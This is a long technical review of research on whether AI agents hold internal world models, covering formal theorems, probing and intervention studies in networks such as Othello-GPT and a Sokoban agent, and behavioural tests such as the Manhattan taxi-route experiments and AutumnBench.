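Two of the assumptions can be relaxed. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half. The limit is needed because the two options in an either-or goal have probabilities that add up to one. An agent that always tosses a coin between the buttons therefore succeeds exactly half the time, which is always at least half of the best possible rate, yet its choices reveal nothing about the environment. Below the limit, randomness only loosens the error bound, which rises from about 0.075 to about 0.12 with 50 pushes, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5.

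Cifuentes also proves that the result holds when the agent can't see the state, even if every state looks the same to it. He acknowledges that this is odd, because such an agent may never know where it is. The result still holds because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. An agent that acts at random will eventually have pushed the door 50 times, whether or not it notices, so the only choice it has to make well is which button to press.

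The extension therefore depends on features that real tasks rarely have. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, and all states look alike, a perfect agent needs no knowledge of the dynamics. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions one could recover from an agent with goals of that kind. He also warns that the result might not hold if slow success counted for less, because wandering at random would no longer be optimal. People who use language-model agents usually judge them by observable results, such as whether the tests pass, and care how long they take.

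Cifuentes's last extension makes the theorem require less of the agent. The original proof uses goals that combine a huge number of sequences, one for every order in which the openings could occur. Cifuentes shows that goals with only two sequences are enough, and that the error then shrinks faster as the goals get longer.

### Agents that face changing rules

All these results concern a fixed environment. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) had earlier studied agents whose environment changes. They proved that an agent that performs well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate model of which variables influence which, called a causal model.

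Richens and colleagues argue that this takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing many goals in one environment. Suppose a door has a lock and a warning lamp that always change together. The transition function gives the probability of each combination of lock and lamp after each action, which is all an agent needs for any goal while the door stays as it is. But those probabilities are the same whether the lock controls the lamp or the lamp circuit controls the lock, so an agent that knows only the probabilities can't predict whether cutting the wire to the lamp would affect the lock.

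In these proofs the agent is told the task or the change it faces. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that has to find this out for itself, which is closer to the position of a foundation agent in an unfamiliar game. The agent sees the state but isn't told which of several possible sets of rules, called domains, is in force. If two domains call for different actions in the same state, for the same goal, then an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have a different memory in one domain than in the other when it reaches that state.

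The proof gives a minimum for the difference. Write TV for the total variation distance between the two distributions of memories, which runs from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. Then

TV ≥ 1 − η₁ − η₂, where η = ε / (ρ γᵗ g)

for each domain. Here ε is how far the agent's total reward falls short of the best possible, ρ is the minimum probability that a near-optimal agent reaches the critical state at time t, γ is the discount and g is the value lost by a wrong action there. If the agent is sure to reach the state, discounting is negligible, a wrong action costs 1 and the agent's shortfall is 0.1 in each domain, the distance is at least 0.8. Someone who could read the memory would then be able to name the domain correctly at least 90% of the time, if both were equally common.

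One stored bit, meaning "the controls are reversed here", would be enough for this without being a model of anything, with the rest of the agent's knowledge in its weights. Competent action alone implies only this first result. To show that the memory also encodes the dynamics, Yamin and colleagues further assume that it is sufficient to predict the value of a range of one-step goals, such as being in the upper corridor after the next move. If it predicts all of these to within a small error, then two histories that leave the same memory must have nearly the same dynamics, and a decoder exists that turns the memory into approximate transition probabilities. The conclusion is close to the assumption, because a memory that can predict the chance of every next-step result already contains a model of the next step.

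### The test in ForkWorld

Yamin and colleagues illustrated both results in a grid world called ForkWorld. A corridor leads to a fork with one arm going up and the other down. The agent knows which end it has to reach, but in half of the episodes the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. An agent that guesses which arm to take at the fork and sticks to it succeeds 50% of the time.

| Agent | Success rate (average of eight training runs) |
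|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
| Sees the last three steps | 88% |
| Recurrent network, sees states | 75% |
| Recurrent network, sees states and actions | 78% |
| No memory, but told the domain | 100% |
| Recurrent network, told the domain | 78% |

The agent without memory did worse than guessing because it often stayed at the fork until time ran out. The recurrent networks did no better when they were told the domain, which suggests that they failed because they were hard to train, not because they lacked information.

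The researchers also trained a simple classifier to identify the domain from each agent's internal state at the fork. On the first visit, it did no better than chance for any agent that had not been told the domain. On later visits, after the agent had tried an arm and come back, it was right 97% to 100% of the time for agents with memory and 50% of the time for the one without. Predicting the next position at the fork from the agent's internal state and action was harder. For the recurrent network that saw only states, 17% of predictions were wrong, compared with 46% when always guessing the most common result. For the agent that saw the last three steps, 33% were wrong, compared with 47%. That agent reached the goal more often than the recurrent networks, so greater success did not come with a more readable model here.

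ForkWorld does not quite meet the theorem's conditions, though. The theorem compares the agent with one that acts as if it already knew the domain, but the corridor contains no clues to the domain. Any real agent has to waste a move or two finding out, which is more than the theorem allows when a wrong turn does so little harm. The theorem therefore applies where the clues come before the decision that depends on them. It does not cover an agent that has to experiment at the point of decision, even if the agent experiments well.

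### What follows for language-model agents

A language-model agent breaks most of the theorem's assumptions. It doesn't see the full state, and developers often have it choose its words partly at random. It can irreversibly delete a file or send an email, and the websites it uses change without notice. Cifuentes's extensions cover hidden states and randomness, but only for goals that concern the true state and have no deadline. The theorem also requires a minimum level of success on a whole class of goals, while a benchmark measures average success on a sample of tasks.

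The extraction algorithm also uses the agent's first action, so the agent must be competent before it has done anything, which an agent in a new game isn't. Someone could let it explore first, then ask it the either-or questions with the transcript still in its context. If its answers revealed the rules, the world model might be in the agent's weights, the transcript, notes or a program the agent had written. The theorem applies to the policy as a whole, so it doesn't show which.

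The number of questions would also become unmanageable. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and each combination needs several questions. A coding agent's environment has far more states. Richens and colleagues say that scalable versions of the algorithm have yet to be developed.

How much the theorem matters for such agents depends largely on what one expects a "general" agent to do. An either-or goal about 50 pushes is in effect a bet on the door, so it is not very surprising that an agent that wins such bets must know the odds. Few users ask for anything like that, but ordinary tasks contain choices of the same form. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine itself or look for an engineer, and should compare its chances of success with each. They expect that a similar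 proof would work for many other sets of tasks, but they have not identified which everyday tasks would be enough.

They also conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents, and that this removes a main reason for avoiding explicit models. The first conclusion is fair if it means that no training method can produce a general long-horizon agent that lacks information about the dynamics. The second is less clear. If model-free training did produce a general agent, it would also have produced an implicit model, so a developer who finds such training easier could take the theorem as reassurance.

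### Recoverable or used?

Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a model, but do not show that the agent uses it to plan. For example, an imaginary agent might consist of an enormous table that lists the right action for every goal and history. The either-or questions would recover the transition probabilities from it perfectly, but the agent only looks up one entry at a time and never computes a prediction. The probabilities emerge only when somebody compares the table's entries for many different goals.

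No real agent could be such a table, because by Cifuentes's count the number of goals grows exponentially with their depth, even if each goal contains only two sequences. A network of limited size has to compress, and storing the dynamics once is an efficient way to serve many goals. This is a good reason to expect something like a real model in a very general agent. The theorem doesn't include this argument about size and training, but Wentworth's version does, as the condition that the agent store no more than it needs. For an agent that is competent at a narrower range of tasks, a large collection of rules of thumb might take less storage than a model.

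Extraction can also recover less than the agent knows. An agent may understand the door perfectly but plan badly, so its choice of button is a poor guide to its knowledge. Richens and colleagues show that if the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model, the method still recovers that model, whether or not it is correct. For example, an agent that wrongly believed the 70% door opened half the time would reveal its mistake by switching buttons at k = 5 instead of 7.

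## Can a model of the environment be found inside the network?

An agent's choices can show that it has information about the environment's dynamics, but not where that information is or whether the agent uses it to make predictions. Researchers can look for the information directly in the network's activations. In small networks trained on a single environment, they have found representations of the state, the agent's planned moves and even much of the transition function, and have changed the network's behaviour by editing these representations. The evidence from language-model agents is weaker. Their activations often contain the state, but editing it has less effect, and agents that reason in text seem to work out many of the consequences of their actions in that text.

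### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a fact about the environment from a network's activations. To look for information about the latch in the lever-and-door environment, a researcher could run a language model on many transcripts, record its activations at the end of each as a vector h, and label each vector by whether the latch was free. A linear probe computes a probability for each label as softmax(Wh), where W is a matrix learned in training. If the probe is accurate on new transcripts, the activations contain information about the latch.

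The probe's success alone shows little. If the door always starts latched, it is unlatched only after the agent has pulled the lever, so the probe may only be detecting the word "pull". Activations contain information about the input even in an untrained network. Researchers therefore train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights, or on the raw input, and check whether the probe on the trained network does better than that baseline.

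A large probe can also fit almost any set of labels. Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, check for this by swapping the real labels for arbitrary ones that a probe can only memorise. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the arbitrary ones. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) applies this check to a language-model agent that has to track a hidden state. After reinforcement learning, the probe beat chance by 0.30 to 0.43, with a selectivity of 0.26 to 0.59. The results were about the same before training, so rewarding the agent neither added nor removed the state information.

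Even a selective probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. The network might compute the state of the latch as a by-product and choose its actions from something else. The second step is therefore an intervention, in which the researcher edits the activations to change the probe's output from "latched" to "free", leaves the transcript alone, and checks whether the agent now pushes the door. The researcher also tries a random edit of the same size as a control, because any large disturbance can alter behaviour. A failed intervention is harder to interpret, since the network may hold the same information in several places.

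### Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) applied both steps to a transformer trained on the board game Othello. In Othello, a new disc flips every line of the opponent's discs that it encloses, so one move can change many squares. The researchers trained an eight-layer network to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. They gave it neither the board nor the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Othello has four possible opening moves, and when the researchers removed all games that began with a particular one of them from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised games cannot explain the result.

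Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. The best linear probe was wrong 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% error rate on an untrained network. A probe with two layers was wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with 25.4% on an untrained network.

In the intervention, the researchers adjusted the network's activations until the probe's output for one chosen square changed, for example from white to black. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal predictions and missed legal moves as errors. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had not changed. Over another 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59.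 Its training had included nothing like those positions, so it must have been working out the legal moves from its representation of the board.

Li and colleagues concluded that this representation was essentially nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the linear probes had been trained on the wrong labels. The network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. *From Tokens to States* (2026) reports that linear probes trained on matching labels read the board with more than 99% accuracy.

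The probes read the present state of the board from Othello-GPT, which is not yet a world model in the sense used here. But the network receives only moves, so it has to flip the discs to arrive at the right board, and it must contain the rule for doing so in some form. The experiments do not show whether it can also predict the board that would result from a move it has not yet been given.

### Planned moves in a Sokoban agent

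In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that, unlike Othello-GPT, has a goal. It plays Sokoban, where it has to push four boxes onto four targets in a small maze. It cannot pull, so one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The agent is a recurrent network trained by model-free reinforcement learning for 250 million steps. Its memory is a grid that matches the board, and it runs three rounds of computation before each move. Earlier researchers had noticed that agents of this type solve more puzzles when given extra time to compute, and suspected that the agents were planning.

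Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off the square, with "never" as a possible answer to both. The simplest probes used only the 32 numbers that each layer of the network stores for that square, and they did far better than probes given the raw board. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, these routes became more accurate as it computed. In some examples, the agent replaced a blocked route with a longer one that worked.

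To alter the agent's plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent to walk, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the vector for the correct direction to the start of the long one. The table shows the percentage of levels that the agent then solved by the long route.

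| Layer edited | Walking route, probe vectors | Walking route, random vectors | Box route, probe vectors | Box route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The results for random vectors varied widely between sets, but the averages were far apart. The decoded plans also developed at the same stage of training as the agent's ability to benefit from extra time.

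An agent trained only on reward can learn to form plans and act on them without being given an explicit world model. The theorem of Richens and colleagues predicts this kind of implicit model for very general agents, although this agent is a specialist. The evidence about dynamics is still indirect, because the probes decode what will happen if the agent follows its plan, not what would happen after any action it might try. The best sign that it can judge alternatives is that it abandons blocked routes, but this evidence comes from selected examples. The agent's grid-shaped memory also suits Sokoban unusually well, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

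### Hidden states of language-model agents

Language-model agents are harder to study this way. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful explanations of network internals concern narrow tasks with fixed inputs, whereas an agent's failures build up over long trajectories and its computation may be spread over many steps. Probing also requires access to activations, so the experiments use open-weight models that are much smaller than the leading ones.

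In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) probed GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, as it moved through mazes drawn in text. A two-layer probe identified what was in each cell with up to 75.7% accuracy, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. Its estimates of the agent's and goal's positions were off by less than two steps on average, even on the largest grids. After the model had reasoned in text, the map became harder to decode and the next action became easier to decode. But the prompt contained the whole maze, so the model did not have to infer any of the state, and decoding the map shows mainly that the model retains an imprecise copy of its input.

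In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) set a task in which the agent has to work out the state. Their agents archive unlocked files and must not touch locked ones. The first observation lists which files are locked. Later, a background job reverses the lock on a random file and reports the file's name but not its new setting. To keep track, the agent has to apply very simple dynamics, in which a reversal unlocks a locked file and locks an unlocked one.

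The researchers asked Qwen3-8B whether each file was locked, and measured how often it gave a locked file a higher score than an unlocked one, where 0.5 is chance. Without written reasoning, this rate was 0.99 for files whose listed setting was still current but only 0.28 for files whose lock had since been reversed, so the model's answers tended to follow the outdated listing. Linear probes on the activations did little better than chance on the reversed files, with rates of 0.47 to 0.69. Across all files, the probes were 79% accurate, but a simple classifier that used only the words of the transcript reached 77%. Without that baseline, one might have concluded from the probes' accuracy that the model was tracking the locks.

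When Qwen3-8B reasoned before each command, its score on the reversed files rose to 0.77. Among its attempts to move or delete a file, the share that broke the rule fell from 22.8% to about 2%. To test whether its actions depended on the reasoning, Mouseli and Moayedi swapped in reasoning written for a history that differed only in that the file was unlocked. The model then moved the locked file in 39 of 122 cases, compared with four with its own reasoning. So this model applies the rule in its written reasoning and acts on what it wrote. The newer Qwen3.5-9B also broke the rule much less often when it reasoned, but swapping the reasoning on reversed files changed little.

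### Information that the agent does not use

Other experiments tested whether the network represents the expected results of actions. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested two Qwen2.5 models and GPT-OSS-20B on a 5×5 maze in which the agent sees only the neighbouring cells. For each of the four moves, a linear probe predicted how far the agent would then be from the goal, measured along the shortest path on the map so far. The probe ranked a best move first in at least about 98% of decisions. In 34% to 58% of decisions, depending on the model, the probe was right but the agent chose a worse move. The agent chose a best move when the probe was wrong in at most 1.8% of decisions. The probe was also right when the agent had to go around an obstacle, where a rule based only on distance, ignoring obstacles, fails.

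The same pattern appeared in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Luo and colleagues estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the agent continue 40 times from that click and averaging the rewards. The probe picked the better of two products in 40% to 44% of decisions where the agent picked the worse one, and the reverse happened in 8% to 13%.

A probe trained on the right answers may do some of the evaluation itself, by combining an encoded position with encoded obstacles. The maze result therefore shows that the activations contain enough information to rank the moves, but not that the agent has ranked them. Consistent with this, editing the activations along the probe's directions barely changed the agent's choices.

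Luo and colleagues had more success with a different edit. They compared pairs of observations that differed only in whether one cell was blocked, and learned how the activations changed with the values of the moves. Adding this change at later layers shifted choices towards better moves more consistently than random edits did. When the probe picked the move and this edit promoted it, success on 100 test mazes rose from 14% to 30% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59% to 68% for Qwen2.5-32B. But the gain does not come only from knowledge the agent already had. The probe had learned from a program that knew the shortest paths, and the researchers also replaced moves into known obstacles with the best valid move.

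In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues compared edits to activations with edits to text, using GPT-OSS-20B in a maze with a key and a locked door. Adding a vector associated with a particular action produced that action 3.6% of the time, the same rate as a random vector. Replacing all the activations at one layer for the last 12 words or word fragments of the reasoning with those from a different decision worked 20.8% of the time. Copying in part of the written reasoning from another decision was much more effective, giving that decision's action a probability of about 0.6 or more, compared with at most 0.17 for the action the model had originally chosen. These edits targeted the choice of action rather than the map, so they do not show that the agent ignores its map.

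Models can also learn the layout of an environment from their context without being able to use it reliably. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned unrelated words to the cells of a grid and gave open-weight models a long random walk across it. The activations for neighbouring words became more alike, forming a map of the grid. The researchers then gave examples of a rule, such as "two cells down", and asked the models to apply it to a new word. Accuracy on the 4×4 grid was only about 40%, but some models exceeded 75% when the prompt listed the coordinates of every word. Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" if a probe can decode it but the model does not use it for the task.

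The probes in such experiments may find one representation while the agent acts on another, less accurate one. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) argues that this would explain the gap between the agent's estimates and its actions but not remove it, because the agent would still fail to act on an accurate estimate available to it. The paper adds that the same gap appears when agents state their beliefs in words, without a probe. In three examples from Okcu and colleagues, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

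### One model or many heuristics?

Some researchers doubt that networks contain anything as unified as a world model. In their view, a network holds many local rules that each work in some situations. For the door, one rule might make "opens" more likely if "pull" appears earlier in the text, and another might do so after a failed push. Together, these rules could predict well in familiar cases. A probe could also read the latch's state from their combined effect, even though no part of the network represents how the door works.

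The clearest evidence for this view comes from studies of arithmetic and measurement rather than of agents. In 2025, Nikankin and colleagues examined the neurons that language models use for arithmetic and described what they found as a "bag of heuristics". *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) extends the idea to quantities with units. For instance, a rule that uses only the numbers would rank 500 metres above three kilometres. The paper tests whether such rules or the correct method better predicts a model's answers and its responses to interventions.

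A network can also combine local rules with a structured representation of its environment. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a transformer on Sudoku solutions and found single neurons that each detect when only one digit is possible in a particular cell and then promote that digit. Each of these neurons implements a local rule, but the network also represents the board by rows, columns and boxes, the units to which the rules of Sudoku apply.

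The most detailed reply is *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026), which examines a network that had been used as evidence against world models. Vafa and colleagues had trained the network on random taxi routes through Manhattan and concluded from its output that it had no coherent street map. For each intersection, Beckmann and colleagues averaged the network's activations over the moments when the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average. The resulting vectors identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. Swapping one vector for another made the network continue the route as if the taxi had moved.

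Beckmann and colleagues also found much of the transition function. They inserted the vector for an intersection, gave the network a move such as "NE", and checked which intersection's vector grew most. For 76.6% of the streets they tested, this was the correct next intersection out of more than 4,000. In a separate test, linear probes predicted the next intersection from the activations and the move with 89.2% accuracy on intersections not used to train the probes.

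The researchers traced the network's illegal turns to how it stores the map. The vectors for different intersections share a small number of dimensions and overlap, so on long and unusual routes the signal for the true position can become so weak that another intersection's vector takes over, leaving the network with the wrong position on a good map. When the researchers strengthened the correct vector after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

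The heuristic view fits better for a network of the same size that learned from near-shortest routes instead of random walks.

| Measure | Random walks | Near-shortest routes |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | 99.6% | 17.1% |
| Next intersection predicted correctly | 89.2% | 12.2% |
| Typical error when researchers set the direction of travel | 18.1° | 23.2° |
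| Rides without an illegal turn | 91.5% | 74.7% |

That network has learned a usable sense of direction but only parts of the map. Routes from a taxi that always drives almost straight to its destination do little to teach a network where the other turns lead, whereas a wandering taxi's routes include all of those turns.

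## How can a world model be tested from behaviour alone?

Beckmann and colleagues found most of a street map by reading a network's activations, but outsiders cannot do this with the leading models because the developers keep the weights private. A behavioural test relies only on what a system predicts or does. The two most obvious measures are how often it predicts the next step correctly and how much reward it earns, but a system can score well on either without a coherent model of its environment.

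### Why the obvious measures mislead

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns until it is full. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but if each column holds 1,000 discs, its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions.

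A model whose next-step predictions are right after every possible sequence has provably recovered the rules completely. Being right after almost every sequence guarantees very little, because the state may matter only in the remaining cases. In *EnvSimBench* (2026), seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted the state correctly for 99% to 100% of the actions that left it unchanged, but for only 19% to 25% of those that changed it.

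Reward can be misleading evidence of a world model because an agent may have memorised a solution or been lucky. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that acts at random in 43 small grid worlds, each with a target arrangement to reach. The agent reached the target within 1,000 steps in 40% of attempts on average, and in every attempt in nine of the worlds.

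### Routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues used environments that they could describe exactly as a deterministic finite automaton. Such an automaton has a finite set of states and a rule that, for each state and symbol, either gives the next state or rejects the symbol as illegal. The tester knows the automaton in advance, unlike an agent that has to work one out by experiment.

The map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street, each with a compass direction. A taxi ride becomes a sequence of symbols: the origin, the destination, the direction of each move and an end marker. The state consists of the taxi's current intersection and its destination, so there are about 21 million possible states. A direction is legal if a street leaves the intersection that way, and the end marker is legal only at the destination.

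Two routes that lead to the same state must allow exactly the same continuations. Conversely, by the Myhill–Nerode theorem, any two different states of a minimal automaton differ in at least one continuation. The difference can take several moves to appear, so a test of only the next move can miss it. For example, if a column in the disc game has room for three more discs on one board and ten on another, only a sequence that drops at least four discs into that column distinguishes the boards.

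Vafa and colleagues turn both requirements into tests. They count a continuation as accepted if the network gives every step in it a probability above 1%. For two routes, let D be the set of continuations that are legal after the first route but not after the second, and let B be those in D that become illegal only at their last step. Let Dₘ and Bₘ be the same sets with "accepted by the network" in place of "legal". Then

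recall = |B ∩ Dₘ| / |B| and precision = |Bₘ ∩ D| / |Bₘ|.

Recall is the share of the real differences that the network reproduces, and precision is the share of the network's differences that are real. If four continuations separate two intersections and the network gets one of them right, its recall is 0.25. The distinction test averages recall and precision over pairs of routes that lead to different states. The compression test uses pairs that lead to the same state, where no real differences exist, so precision is 0 if the network separates the two routes at all and 1 if it doesn't.

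The researchers trained transformers on three kinds of route: shortest routes, near-shortest routes produced by randomly altering the street lengths, and random walks.

| Measure | Shortest | Near-shortest | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal next turn | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Intersection identified by a linear probe | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
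| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% chance | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% chance | 0% | 0% | 74% |

All three networks look excellent on the first two measures, but the two that learned from shortest or near-shortest routes do badly on both new tests. The network that learned from random walks tells different states apart almost perfectly, but treats two routes to the same state differently about half the time. The compression test is strict, because a pair of routes fails if even one continuation crosses the 1% threshold after one route but not the other.

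The researchers tested detours by replacing some of a network's turns with random legal ones and letting it continue, always leaving a way to reach the destination. Every route has fewer than 100 turns, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn means less than one detour per trip on average. Even so, almost a third of the routes failed for the network trained on shortest routes. The network trained on random walks did much better. Its success rate fell to 51% when the researchers raised the chance of a detour to 75% and, instead of a random turn, chose the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability.

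Vafa and colleagues also drew a map from each network's routes. Their algorithm follows a route along real streets for as long as it can, and adds a false street only when it has no other way to continue. For the random-walk network, the map contains streets labelled "north-west" that run east, and streets that pass over others. As a control, the researchers randomly changed directions in correct routes, as often as the network made errors. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the network's model of the city is incoherent.

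That control covers only isolated errors, though. Beckmann and colleagues later traced the network's illegal turns to its losing track of its position on a good map. It is hard to tell from the routes alone whether a network has a bad map or tracks its position poorly.

The same tests revealed a difference between two Othello networks that had scored about equally on earlier measures. The network trained on championship games usually failed to treat two openings that lead to the same board as equivalent, and its play broke down as soon as detours were introduced. The network trained on artificially generated games did well on both tests, and almost all of its games stayed legal despite detours. As with the taxi routes, networks learned more of the rules from varied data than from expert data.

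Vafa and colleagues also gave language models seating puzzles with three people and three seats. The state is the set of arrangements that fit all the statements so far. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a unique answer, but its compression precision was 0.21 and its distinction recall was 0.56. When two sets of statements left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further statements were possible.

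Random samples of routes or games can miss rare failures. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*, search for failures in chess models instead. Their programs choose legal moves meant to force the model to predict an illegal move next. One illegal prediction proves that the model does not always follow the rules, but a model that makes none may still fail against a better attack.

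### Learning from a few examples

All these tests use the task the networks were trained on, or something close to it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called an inductive bias probe to examine how a network learns something new. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some rules over others when many fit the data. If a network organises its inputs by the state of the environment, a few examples should lead it to a rule that depends on the state. The probe tests for a world model that represents the state, rather than one that predicts how the state changes.

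Suppose a network has learned to predict transcripts from the lever-and-door environment. A researcher gives each state a random label, 0 or 1, and trains the network further on a few labelled transcripts. Starting at the door, "walk, pull" and "walk, wait, pull" both end in the lever room with the latch free. A network that tracks the state should therefore give them the same label, even if it has seen the label of only one. The researcher repeats this with many random labellings D, each time with a fresh copy of the network, and compares the predictions m_D for pairs of inputs x and x′:

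R-IB = P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′)] when x and x′ lead to the same state,

D-IB = P[m_D(x) ≠ m_D(x′)] when they lead to different states.

Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A good model needs to score high on both, because a network that gives every input the same label gets a perfect R-IB without distinguishing between any of the inputs.

In one test, an agent moves left and right along a line of five positions. A transformer trained to predict the agent's moves always ranked a legal move first, but scored only 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, a transformer trained on games scored 0.70 and 0.62, while an untrained copy scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, training did not make the transformer rely more on the state of the board.

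Yet the network had learned something useful about the board. When the researchers trained both versions to identify which player had more discs, the one already trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the other. A network can therefore score low on the probe and still have information about the state.

The researchers found a likely reason for the low Othello scores. The transformer was worse at distinguishing two boards that allowed the same next moves (0.46) than two that allowed different ones (0.63). It doesn't need to distinguish boards with the same legal next moves in order to predict a legal move.

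In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the shape of planetary orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravitation that applies to many other problems. For their main example, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems to see whether learning to predict orbits would lead it to learn Newton's mechanics. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then gave it 100 small tasks, each with 100 examples, that depended on the state in Newton's mechanics, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Its answers did not follow the state, since it treated orbits in nearly the same state differently and gave much the same answer for orbits whose states were far apart.

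They then trained the network further to predict the strength of the force between a planet and its sun, and used a program to search for a formula that summarised the network's predictions. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers replaced the network with a simple method that had access to the true state, the program found the correct law every time.

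A planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about its mass, which the force depends on, so the researchers included two labelled points from each test orbit in the training data. The masses stay the same along an orbit, which left only the effect of distance to work out. The researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and this time the program found F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

The failure may have more to do with the network's design than with learning from prediction. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that transformers do learn a Newtonian model if they have a few simple, general biases. One is spatial smoothness, which the 2025 network lacked. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each as a separate symbol, so it had to learn from data which bins were close together. Another is temporal locality, a preference for explaining the next position by the most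 recent ones. The paper also finds that the length of the context determines which model of planetary motion a transformer learns.

Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions and the force at ten of them, with no hint that these values were forces. Most of their predictions for the other positions were poor. The models were trained on many descriptions of Newton's law, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied. The full probe would have required training these models further, which outsiders cannot do. The probe also requires the tester to specify the state in advance, so it can't reveal unexpected ways a network organises its inputs.

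### WorldTest and AutumnBench

The networks in these experiments learned from data chosen for them, but a foundation agent in a new environment has to decide for itself what to try. WorldTest, a protocol by Warrier and colleagues, therefore begins by letting the agent explore an environment without reward for as long as it chooses, resetting it at any time. The agent knows what type of test will follow, but not the specific test. The protocol then places the agent in a modified version of the environment with an explicit goal and scores its success there.

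Formally, the protocol is a function

τ(M, ξ) = (M′, R, H),

which turns the original environment M and a randomly drawn question ξ into a new environment M′, a scoring rule R and a number of steps H. The score depends only on what the agent sees and does in M′, so the same test works for a person, a neural network or a program.

AutumnBench applies this protocol to 43 grid worlds, most of them 16 by 16 cells. Some resemble board games or Atari games, and others imitate things like plant growth. Chance affects what happens in 17 of the 43 worlds. The agent can press an arrow key, click on a cell, reset the world, or do nothing for one step (a "no-op"). Each world has three tasks, 129 in total.

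In masked-frame prediction, the agent watches a recording with some areas hidden and chooses from six options what the hidden area of the last frame contains. If the lever-and-door environment were part of the benchmark, the recording might show someone pulling the lever, walking back and pushing the door, with the door hidden in the last frame.

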